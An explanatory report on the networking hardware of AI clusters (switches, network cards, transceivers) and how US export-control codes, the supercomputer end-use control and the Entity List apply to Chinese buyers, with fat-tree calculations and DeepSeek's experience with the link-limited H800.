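# Networking equipment for Chinese AI clusters under US export controls

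## What does the network in an AI cluster do, and who makes its parts?

An AI cluster is a group of specialised chips, from a few dozen to more than a hundred thousand, that work together to train or run an AI model. Its networking equipment consists of the switches, network cards, cables and optical modules that carry data between those chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most public debate has been about those AI chips rather than the network, although many of the chips in the switches and network cards in Chinese data centres come from two US companies, Nvidia and Broadcom. Whether this gives the US government useful leverage over Chinese AI depends partly on how many of these parts a cluster needs and who else can make them.

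### Why training spreads over many chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take too long to train it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculate how many chips are needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They allow 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, or about 6.5 terabytes in total. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, of which they count 80% as usable, so holding the model takes at least 102 chips. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) within 60 days takes many more, about 18,500 H100s if each sustains 40% of its peak speed. Meta reports that it used more than 16,000.

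Chips that share a job this way have to keep exchanging results, and what they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. Large training runs usually combine several ways of dividing it.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. Each group computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter. The groups must sum their gradients before they update the model, so that the copies stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gradient data at two bytes per parameter, or 256 megabytes per update for a small model of 128 million parameters. The same rule gives about 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, divided among the chips that hold one copy.

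Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips. The chips pass along activations, the intermediate results that one layer produces and the next takes as input. Xu and colleagues calculate that for 8,192 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, 268 megabytes of activations cross each boundary between chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's output, so the chips must repeatedly combine these parts within every layer, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers.

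In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips, so the cluster's network has to carry each token to the right chips and bring the results back. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, selects eight of 256 experts for each token. Some experts get many more tokens than others, which makes this traffic bursty and hard to plan for.

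Avesani and colleagues point out that a few slow chips can hold up the entire job because the chips work in step. A chip waiting for data does no useful work, so a poor network wastes expensive chips.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

These exchanges need very different speeds. When eight chips combine one set of partial results in tensor parallelism, each has to send about 470 megabytes, by Xu and colleagues' calculation. Finishing in one to two milliseconds takes 235 to 470 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of outgoing bandwidth per chip. The network cards they treat as current run at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 100 GB/s, which several chips may have to share. Gradient sums are also large, but they come only once per update.

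Operators therefore build two networks. The scale-up network uses very fast links to join the AI chips inside one server, rack or group of racks, so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's scale-up link is NVLink, and Huawei has its own protocol, UnifiedBus, for its Ascend chips. The scale-out network joins those servers or racks into a cluster of thousands of chips. Engineers try to keep tensor and expert traffic on the scale-up network and send gradient sums over the scale-out network, though in models with many experts, expert traffic often spills onto the scale-out network too.

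No fixed number of chips separates scale-up from scale-out networks. Xu and colleagues define a scale-up network by the bandwidth and delay it can sustain for a given workload, and some now span multiple racks. Broadcom designed its Tomahawk Ultra switch chip for scale-up networks and its Tomahawk 6 mainly for scale-out, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*, but the Tomahawk 6 can be used for both. Dell'Oro Group (2026), a market research firm, found that scale-out networks and links between sites dominated sales of Ethernet switches for AI, and expected scale-up sales to start only in the second half of 2026.

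### One message, from chip to chip

DeepSeek described its cluster in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Each server holds eight Nvidia H800 chips and eight network cards, one per chip. NVLink provides 200 GB/s inside the server, while a network card provides 50 GB/s.

In the older arrangement, an AI chip that has to send activations to a chip in another server signals its own server's main processor, which writes a work request for the network card and triggers the transfer. DeepSeek's software bypasses the processor by letting the AI chip write the request to the card directly. The card reads the data straight from the chip's memory, divides it into packets and adds a header with the destination address to each.

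At the card's port, a small module called an optical transceiver converts the electrical signal into light. The light travels through a glass fibre to a switch, where a second transceiver converts it back. Over a few metres, copper cables can carry the signal without transceivers. The switch chip reads the packet's header, looks up which port leads towards the destination and forwards the packet. If both servers connect to the same switch, the packet goes directly to the receiving server. Otherwise, it goes up to a switch in a higher layer and back down through another switch, and transceivers convert the signal to light and back on every fibre along the way. The receiving card then writes the data into the target chip's memory.

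A message crosses the network in millionths of a second. DeepSeek measured 2.8 microseconds for a 64-byte message between servers on the same switch and 3.7 microseconds between servers on different switches. Delay grows with the size of the network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, describes a network that spans several buildings. On that network, a message to another rack in the same zone takes seven times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

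### RDMA, InfiniBand and RoCE

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. Ordinary network traffic passes through each machine's operating system, which may copy the data several times and keeps the processor busy. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this software becomes the bottleneck. With RDMA, the network cards move data directly between the two machines' memories.

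RDMA can run over more than one kind of network. One is InfiniBand, a complete standard with its own cards, links and switches, and RDMA built in. It began as an industry-wide project. Mellanox's *Introduction to InfiniBand*, a white paper from the early 2000s, lists Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Sun on the steering committee. Nvidia, which bought Mellanox in 2020, is now the main seller.

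The alternative is RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which runs RDMA on Ethernet, the standard most data centres already use. The original version worked only within a single local network. RoCE v2 wraps each message in ordinary internet packets, so routers can pass it on and the network can grow much larger.

DeepSeek found that RoCE took 3.6 microseconds to send data between machines on the same switch and 5.6 across switches, compared with 2.8 and 3.7 for InfiniBand. But InfiniBand equipment costs significantly more, and its switches typically have 64 ports, while RoCE switches commonly have 128. RoCE's default routing method also tended to put several large data streams on the same link, which caused severe congestion in DeepSeek's tests. Routing that adapts to the state of the network did much better. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* concluded in 2025 that RoCE did not yet fully meet the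 needs of large AI systems.

Buyers have still moved towards Ethernet. It accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group, which names Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the adopters. InfiniBand sales also grew, but more slowly. For a country worried about its suppliers, the choice matters for more than speed, because an operator that chooses InfiniBand depends largely on Nvidia, while one that chooses RoCE can buy from many switch vendors.

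### How many switches a cluster needs

The number of ports on a switch determines how large a network can grow before it needs another layer. The usual reference design is the fat-tree, a layered arrangement of switches that gives every pair of endpoints full bandwidth. An endpoint here is one port on a network card, and a server like DeepSeek's has one for each AI chip. The fat-tree goes back to telephone-style switching networks. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat popularised it for data centres in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (2008), as a way to build a large network from many cheap, identical switches.

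Take switches with *k* ports each. In a two-layer fat-tree, every switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports (*k*/2) for endpoints and the other half for links to the top layer. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch, so there can be at most *k* bottom switches. This gives:

- endpoints = *k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2
- switches = *k* + *k*/2 = 3*k*/2

A third layer multiplies the size. In the standard construction, which *Post-Quantum Cryptography in Data Centres* (2026) sets out, there are *k* groups of switches called pods. Each pod has *k*/2 edge switches, which connect to the endpoints, and *k*/2 aggregation switches above them. A further (*k*/2)² core switches join the pods to one another. Each edge switch again serves *k*/2 endpoints, so:

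- endpoints = *k* × *k*/2 × *k*/2 = *k*³/4
- switches = *k* × (*k*/2 + *k*/2) + (*k*/2)² = 5*k*²/4

A two-layer network of 64-port switches connects 64²/2 = 2,048 endpoints and needs 96 switches. A three-layer network connects 64³/4 = 65,536 endpoints and needs 5,120 switches.

The switch chip determines the port count. A chip's capacity, measured in terabits per second (Tb/s), equals the number of ports times the speed of each. A 25.6 Tb/s chip can run 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, and a 51.2 Tb/s chip can run 128. The formulas give the following results for three chip sizes.

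| Switch chip capacity | Ports at 400 Gb/s (*k*) | Two layers: endpoints | Two layers: switches | Three layers: endpoints | Three layers: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 Tb/s | 32 | 512 | 48 | 8,192 | 1,280 |
| 25.6 Tb/s | 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 | 5,120 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 128 | 8,192 | 192 | 524,288 | 20,480 |

A cluster with 8,192 endpoints thus needs 192 switches if the operator can get 51.2 Tb/s chips, and 1,280 if it can only get 12.8 Tb/s chips. The weaker chips can still connect the cluster, but they require almost seven times as many switches, as well as more optics. Each level of links in a full fat-tree has as many fibres as there are endpoints, and every fibre has a transceiver at both ends. If all the links are optical, a two-layer network needs four transceivers per endpoint and a three-layer network needs six.

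Extra layers cost money and add delay, so operators try to avoid them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates about $4,400 per endpoint for a two-layer network of 64-port switches and $7,500 for a three-layer one. DeepSeek gave each of the eight cards in a server its own two-layer network. Together, the eight networks can serve 16,384 chips with 768 switches, at the two-layer price. However, a message from one network to another has to pass through a chip or card inside a server.

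Others, such as Meta, accept less than full bandwidth. A full fat-tree would have 2.8 times as much capacity between zones as Meta provides. The fat-tree formulas are therefore a way to compare switch chips, and a real cluster of the same size may need fewer switches.

### Who makes the parts

One company designs the switch chip, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures it. The Next Platform reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, Tomahawk Ultra and Jericho 4 with its 3-nanometre process. A switch vendor mounts the chip on a circuit board, adds ports, power supplies, fans and software, and sells the finished switch. The network cards and transceivers often come from still other companies.

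The table lists the main suppliers of each part. Their products do not necessarily match the fastest available.

| Part | US suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco | Huawei, Centec | Few at high speeds |
| Finished switch | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, HPE, Dell | Huawei, H3C, Ruijie, ZTE | Celestica (Canada), Accton (Taiwan) |
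| Network card | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Intel | Huawei and several start-ups | Few at high speeds |
| Optical transceiver | Coherent, Nvidia | InnoLight, Eoptolink, Accelink | Sumitomo Electric (Japan) |
| Foundry | Intel, GlobalFoundries | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) |

US companies are strongest in switch chips and network cards, and Chinese companies in transceivers. Nvidia is unusual in selling nearly all of these parts. It sells switch chips inside its own switches, network cards, and the transceivers and cables it designs to work with its InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment.

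Switch vendors are often confused with the makers of switch chips, though some companies are both. Nvidia, Cisco and Huawei all use chips of their own design in their switches, while many other vendors buy theirs. *Supported Switch Platforms and NOS*, a compatibility list from the software company Aviz Networks, sorts switches by the chip inside and lists models from Accton, Arista, Celestica, Dell and Supermicro under Broadcom. *Supported Devices*, a similar list from the networking software company Hedgehog, gives the exact chip for each model. Celestica's DS5000, for example, has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s and a Broadcom Tomahawk 5 chip.

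Broadcom's chips are inside products from Celestica and Arista, but Broadcom is not among the leaders in sales rankings from IDC and Dell'Oro Group because both count finished switches. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) gives Nvidia 21.5% and Arista 20.7% of revenue from data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei had 5.8% of the wider Ethernet switch market, which includes office networks. For Ethernet switches in AI clusters alone, Dell'Oro Group ranked Celestica first in the same quarter, just ahead of Nvidia, with Arista third and Cisco fourth.

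A cluster built to avoid one supplier can still end up with parts from another. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with AMD's chips and AMD's Pollara network cards. Its switches are from Arista's 7060 line, which Aviz lists as using Broadcom chips.

A Chinese-branded switch may also contain a US chip, because a Chinese vendor can buy a Broadcom chip, build a switch around it and sell the result under its own name. An operator that replaces its Arista switches with a domestic brand may therefore still depend on Broadcom.

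That makes figures on Chinese dependence hard to interpret. Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that an official survey found "Broadcom switches" made up as much as 90% of the equipment in use in state-controlled data centres. Broadcom mainly sells chips to equipment makers, so the figure probably includes switches that other vendors, including Chinese ones, build with Broadcom chips.

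## Which networking equipment do US export rules restrict?

Under US export rules, an ordinary Chinese company can buy most American switches, network cards and optical transceivers without a licence. Whether a particular sale needs one depends on how the exporter classifies the product, who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover products in the United States, US products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain US parts or rely on US technology.

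### How a code leads to a licence

An exporter starts by finding the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on a list of controlled goods. In the ECCN 4A003, the 4 is the category for computers and the A stands for equipment. Category 5 covers telecommunications in Part 1 and encryption in Part 2.

Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, and a separate chart shows which countries each reason applies to. National security and regional stability controls apply to China, so exporting a product there usually requires a licence if its entry lists either reason. Anti-terrorism controls mainly concern countries such as Iran and North Korea. If an entry lists only the anti-terrorism reason, an exporter can ship the product to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence.

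### Codes for switches, cards and optics

Several Commerce Control List entries could cover the equipment in an AI cluster, with very different consequences. The strictest, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed "for aggregating the performance of 'digital computers'" through external links faster than 2.0 GB/s, according to the August 2026 text of *The Commerce Control List* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The entry is controlled for national security reasons, so classification under it is enough to require a licence for China. Licence exception GBS covers 4A003.g, but only for a group of countries that does not include China.

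The speed limit in 4A003.g hardly narrows the entry. It equals 16 Gb/s, and each of the 64 ports on Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch runs at 400 Gb/s, according to Nvidia's datasheet. The requirement that equipment be "specially designed" matters more. Under the EAR, a product meets it if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for meeting the entry's description, subject to several exclusions. An InfiniBand switch built for supercomputers and AI clusters fits that definition more easily than an Ethernet switch that also carries storage and web traffic. A note to the entry also exempts cables and other passive equipment, connections inside a computer, and "network access controllers", which are the interfaces that connect a machine to a network. The exemption for access controllers probably covers network cards, but a switch is harder to describe as one.

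Entry 4A994 covers computer equipment that 4A003 does not. Its paragraph .j covers equipment for external links between computers at more than 80 megabytes per second, with the same exemptions. This equipment is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

Paragraph .l of 4A994 may also cover switches and network cards. It applies to computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the limits of another entry, 3A991.p. A chip can meet those limits through its computing speed or by moving at least 150 GB/s of data in and out, counting both directions but excluding traffic to memory. A 25.6 Tb/s switch chip far exceeds 150 GB/s, since it can send 3,200 GB/s and receive as much again. A 400 Gb/s network card moves roughly 226 GB/s in total, with 50 GB/s each way on the network side and about 63 GB/s each way over a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection to the server. However,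 paragraph .l and 3A991.p apply only to products that no other entry specifies, and the telecommunications entry may already specify this equipment.

Entry 5A991 covers nearly everything in a data-centre network. It includes packet switches, network cards faster than 33 megabits per second, and transmission equipment with lasers above 1,000 nanometres, including the transceivers for longer fibre links. It also covers single-mode optical cables longer than 50 metres. The 33-megabit limit is dated, since a current 400 Gb/s card is about 12,000 times faster. US rules control these items only for anti-terrorism reasons.

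Encryption can subject networking equipment to stricter export controls. Entry 5A002 covers equipment that encrypts data with keys longer than 56 bits, which includes all modern encryption. It exempts switches and routers whose encryption protects only their own administration, such as an engineer's login. Equipment covered by 5A002 requires a licence for China, but a licence exception called ENC lets exporters ship most of it to non-government customers there after completing certain classification and reporting steps. For example, the security company Trellix lists several of its appliances as 5A002 and "ENC/Unrestricted" in its *Product Matrix by SKU*. Mass-market encryption products fall under 5A992.c, which is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

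Finally, many entries have a .z paragraph for products that also meet the limits for AI chips or contain a chip that does. These limits appear in codes 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers and components that contain them. A card that combined a network interface with a controlled AI chip would fall under a .z paragraph and need a licence for China. The same applies to a complete server with eight such chips, including the network cards installed in it. A separate switch contains no such chip. Quantum-2 switches do some arithmetic on passing data, which Nvidia calls in-network computing, but the AI chip limits apply to processing on a very different scale.

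| Code | What it covers in a cluster | Licence for China from the code alone? | Named in the supercomputer control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A003.g | Equipment that links computers to combine their performance | Yes | Yes |
| 4A994 | Other external links between computers; some assemblies with fast chips | No | Yes |
| 5A991 | Packet switches, network cards, transceivers, long fibre cables | No | No |
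| 5A002 | Networking equipment that encrypts users' data | Yes, but the ENC exception covers most private buyers | Yes |
| 5A992.c | Mass-market products with encryption | No | Yes |
| .z paragraphs | Products in other codes that also meet the AI chip limits | Yes | Yes, through 4A003, 5A002 or 5A992 |

### Who chooses the code

Exporters normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. Nvidia offers a lookup tool that gives classification codes by part number. Nvidia warns that the codes are for information only, can change without notice and do not relieve anyone else of responsibility for complying with the law. A reseller that copies Nvidia's code therefore carries the risk if the code is wrong.

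Small differences between products can change their export classification. In the Extreme Networks forum thread *What is the ECCN and CCATS numbers for EU and US*, a customer, Jakob, asked about several Ethernet switches that predate the current AI boom. An employee gave 5A002 for one model and 5A992 for two smaller ones. Classifications can also go out of date. The employee put the smaller switches under paragraph .a of 5A992, which is now empty.

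Nvidia's network cards have a similar split. The ConnectX-7 has built-in hardware for three common methods of encrypting network traffic (Nvidia, 2025), which suggests that it falls under 5A002 or 5A992. But *NVIDIA Networking*, a page from the British retailer Scan, also lists ConnectX-7 models with encryption disabled or absent. Based on the control list's wording, those models fit 5A991.

An Ethernet switch that has a Broadcom chip and doesn't encrypt users' data also fits 5A991 best. The Quantum-2 is harder to classify because the rules allow an argument for each of three codes. Its main purpose is to make many computers work as one, which matches 4A003.g, and it provides fast external links between them, which matches 4A994.j. It is also a packet switch, which matches 5A991, and a note at the start of Category 4 requires exporters to check computer equipment with network functions against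 the telecommunications entries too. Under 4A003.g, Nvidia would need a licence for every Quantum-2 sold to any Chinese company. Under the other two codes, it would need one only if the buyer or the use was restricted.

### The supercomputer control

Section 744.23 of the EAR adds a licence requirement based on how the buyer will use the product. BIS introduced it in October 2022, in the same rule as the AI chip codes, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

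The EAR define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or at least 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the space is about 1,180 cubic metres. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 how many of Nvidia's H20 chips it takes to reach the limit. The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China. It reaches 74 teraflops in a format called TF32, so:

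200,000 teraflops ÷ 74 teraflops = about 2,703 chips

With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, these chips fill 85 racks. IFP put the racks in two rows with aisles between them and got about 15,300 cubic feet, which is under the limit. To exceed it, an operator would have to spread the racks over more than 2.7 times that volume. IFP notes that the definition doesn't specify whether to count cooling equipment or how much floor space to include.

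The choice of number format matters even more. TF32 occupies 32 bits in memory but calculates with fewer, and IFP counts it as single precision. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the H20 manages only 44 teraflops, so an operator would need about 4,550 chips to reach the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, and IFP considers that cluster a likely breach. Nvidia rates the H800 at about 67 teraflops in ordinary single precision, which puts the cluster at 137 petaflops, well below the limit. In TF32, the same cluster has roughly 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit.

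Even the higher H20 figure is small for a modern AI company. IFP calculates that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and infers that Tencent probably has a larger cluster. This evidence is indirect and depends on IFP's choice of TF32. If the inference is right, anyone who knowingly supplied covered networking equipment to that cluster also needed a licence.

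The rules don't cover all networking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* has two lists of products for supercomputers, and neither includes 5A991, the code that fits most Ethernet switches and transceivers. Both lists include 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. The list for chips also includes 3A001 and 3A991, while the list for computers, electronic assemblies and components also includes 4A003 and 4A004.

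So an exporter that classifies a switch as 4A994 needs a licence to supply it to a Chinese supercomputer, but this part of the rule requires no licence if the exporter can justify classifying the switch as 5A991. Even for 4A994, there is some doubt about the licence requirement, because paragraph .j covers "equipment", while section 744.23 mentions only computers, electronic assemblies and components. An exporter could argue that a finished switch is none of these, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

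For the products it covers, the control applies to installing, running, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer as well as building one, so a replacement network card can need a licence. It also applies to parts that go into equipment for a supercomputer. In principle, that includes a switch chip with a listed code that a US company sells to a Chinese switch vendor.

The restriction applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use, which includes being aware that the use is highly probable. An exporter may not ignore warning signs to avoid finding out. Even so, a chip maker whose products pass through a Chinese switch vendor and a distributor will often not know which data centre they end up in. The seller of a finished InfiniBand network usually knows far more, because it has to plan the network around the number of servers.

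No licence exception applies to this control, so exporters of 5A002 equipment cannot use ENC. BIS presumes denial for China, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside the licence requirement does the same job. Chinese vendors already sell Ethernet switches and Huawei makes network cards, so an exporter can argue that refusal would only send the order to a Chinese competitor.

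BIS can also require licences for 5A991 equipment sold to particular buyers, without rewriting the lists. Under Section 744.23, it can inform a company that sales of any product under the EAR to a given customer need a licence because of the risk of supercomputer use. BIS sent Nvidia a letter about the H20 in April 2025, and a similar letter could cover InfiniBand switches or Broadcom's chips.

### Chinese networking companies on the Entity List

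The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to provide the listed companies below with any product under the EAR, including 5A991 equipment and goods with no specific code. BIS generally presumes that it will deny licence applications, though it has made exceptions, including for some sales to Huawei.

| Company | Role in networking | Entity List status | What the listing stops without a licence |
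|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Switches, switch chips, network cards | Listed since May 2019, with many affiliates, including its chip designer HiSilicon | All supplies under the EAR, including many foreign-made chips that rely on US technology |
| H3C | Switches | Chip unit New H3C Semiconductor Technologies listed since November 2021; no known listing of the parent | Supplies to the chip unit; H3C itself can still buy US switch chips |
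| Centec | Switch chips | Suzhou Centec Communications listed since March 2023 | All supplies under the EAR |
| Sugon | Supercomputers and their networks | Listed since June 2019 | All supplies under the EAR, including some foreign-made products |
| Inspur | Servers and switches | Inspur Group listed since March 2023, several subsidiaries since March 2025 | All supplies under the EAR to the listed companies |
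| ZTE | Switches and telecoms equipment | Listed in March 2016, removed in March 2017 | Nothing under that listing since its removal |
| Ruijie | Switches | No known listing | Nothing |

BIS's listings correlate more with chip design than with switch sales. Huawei and Centec, which are both listed, design switch chips, and BIS listed H3C's chip unit but not H3C itself. Ruijie and H3C sell many finished switches and can still buy Broadcom chips for them, subject to the rules on use.

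A listing restricts what a company can buy, so a listed chip designer has difficulty getting US design software, test equipment and components. It does not prevent a Chinese cloud company from buying Huawei's switches or Centec's chips, and it may help those suppliers at home by making US equipment look less dependable.

In April 2018, BIS cut ZTE off from US exports with a denial order, after finding that the company had made false statements while settling an earlier sanctions case. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and BIS lifted the order that July under a new settlement.

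Traditionally, a listing covered only the organisations it named, so BIS added Inspur's subsidiaries separately. In September 2025, BIS began applying listings automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change for one year as part of a trade truce with China. An exporter that deals with an unlisted subsidiary now has to check whether BIS has extended the suspension. The ownership rule covers only companies that listed ones own, so the listing of H3C's chip unit does not apply to H3C itself.

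An export can also need a licence when the buyer is not on the list. According to *Export Import*, a compliance page from the US chip maker Marvell, section 744.21 of the EAR can require one for products under certain codes when a military organisation will receive or use them.

### One InfiniBand switch, three buyers

Suppose a distributor of Quantum-2 switches receives three enquiries from China. The first comes from a private cloud company with 1,000 H20 chips, or 74 petaflops by IFP's method. The second comes from a research institute that has a small cluster and is on the Entity List. The third comes from another private company, which is building a cluster of 2,800 H20s in a single hall. None of the buyers has military links.

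| Buyer | If the switch is 4A003.g | If it is 4A994 | If it is 5A991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud with 1,000 H20s | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Institute on the Entity List | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Private cluster with 2,800 H20s | Licence | Licence, if the distributor knows of the use | No licence, unless BIS has told it otherwise |

The restrictions on sales to the large cluster depend on the equipment's classification code, which also determines whether an ordinary customer like the first can buy freely. The code makes no difference for the institute.

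The distributor would almost certainly notice the size of the third project from its switch order. A cluster of 2,800 chips in 350 servers that uses DeepSeek's design of eight separate networks has 350 endpoints on each network. A Quantum-2 switch in the bottom layer can connect 32 endpoints, so each network needs 11 switches in that layer and at least six above it, or about 136 switches across all eight networks. An order that large for one site should prompt the distributor to ask how many chips the site will have.

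Small orders are harder to judge. The private cloud might buy 50 switches for its 1,000 chips and triple the size of the cluster a year later. The distributor would have done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this, but after the expansion it would need a licence to supply 4A994 parts for the cluster, including spares. The buyer could also pass its switches on to a larger cluster elsewhere in China. The EAR cover such transfers within a country, but BIS is far less likely to notice a resold switch than a shipment leaving the United States.

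### What changed in 2026

The year's main changes concerned AI chips, and only one proposal reportedly covered networking hardware directly.

The first change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and created a way to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Total processing performance is the EAR's measure of an AI chip's computing power, based on its operations per second and the length of the numbers it handles. Exporters must also show that US customers will not face delays, limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what they ship to US customers, and have samples tested by an independent US laboratory.

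The exporter must report each chip's interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), but the rule sets no maximum. It also does not add switches, network cards or transceivers to the new route.

That omission could matter for a cluster of H200s. By Nvidia's published speeds, about 400 H200s reach the supercomputer limit in TF32, or about 3,000 in ordinary single precision. Most clusters worth building would have more than 400. BIS can consider the chips case by case under the January rule, but a 4A994 switch for the same cluster still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter can point to an equivalent foreign product. Some ordinary switches therefore face stricter rules than the AI chips they connect. BIS could still approve both, because a presumption of denial doesn't prevent it from granting a licence.

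In March, news outlets reported on a draft rule that would have covered networking hardware as well as AI chips. The government withdrew the draft, so it never applied to sellers of switches or network cards.

On 31 May, BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Guidance explains how BIS interprets existing rules and cannot by itself add products to the control list. Section 744.23 already required a licence for Chinese-owned companies outside China to receive certain AI chips, computers that contain them and products in the .z paragraphs. It does not list 5A991, 4A994 or 4A003.g on its own. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a licence to receive such AI servers, but this requirement does not cover separate switches for connecting them.

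The latest rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them. The requirement applies to the chips, so an ordinary switch does not trigger it. The older supercomputer control applies only to supercomputers in or bound for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, so it does not cover data centres elsewhere. A US company therefore faces fewer restrictions when it sells switches to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers than when it sells them for an identical cluster in Shanghai.

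## Did limiting the speed of links between chips hold China back?

From October 2022 to November 2023, a chip's link speed helped decide whether Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with chips that had slower links but the same computing power for AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips and has described in detail how it dealt with the slower links, so its experience is the best available test of whether slow links can hold a developer back. They made training somewhat less efficient and required a lot of engineering work, but did not stop DeepSeek from training one of the strongest models of 2024.

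### The 600 GB/s test

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created the code 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A chip fell under the code, and so needed a licence for China, only if it reached both of these thresholds:

- It could move at least 600 GB/s in and out, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory.
- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers came to at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches this score exactly.

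Exporters had to use the highest speeds listed in the manufacturer's manuals or brochures. The link threshold also applied to chips that were "programmable to have" the speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by lowering the speed with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip until 2022, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s. The newer H100 exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin.

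The test applied to the AI chip itself, which in practice meant NVLink, because network cards and switches are separate products. Switch chips do too little arithmetic to reach the processing threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later confirmed that it had not meant these controls to cover telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches. The test did not stop a Chinese buyer from connecting slower AI chips with the fastest InfiniBand equipment on sale.

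### The A800 and H800

Nvidia had to bring only one of the two figures under the limit, and it chose link speed. In November 2022, Reuters reported on a new Nvidia chip for China, the A800, with a chip-to-chip speed of 400 GB/s (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C already had products with the A800, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, and about $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales were at stake.

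Nvidia followed in 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, according to DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the speed as 300 GB/s, but DeepSeek's figure is more reliable because its engineers ran the chips. Nvidia also reduced the H800's double-precision speed, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training AI models.

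The H800's NVLink speed of 400 GB/s was close to the most that the rule allowed. The 600 GB/s limit also counted the chip's PCIe connection to the rest of the server, which adds about 126 GB/s in both directions combined. NVLink consists of separate links of 50 GB/s each, and the H800 uses eight of them, for a total of about 526 GB/s with PCIe. Nvidia could have added one more link, but a second would have taken the chip over the limit.

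Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800's slower links were a significant downgrade for data centres that rely on thousands of chips. DeepSeek's cluster was about that size.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

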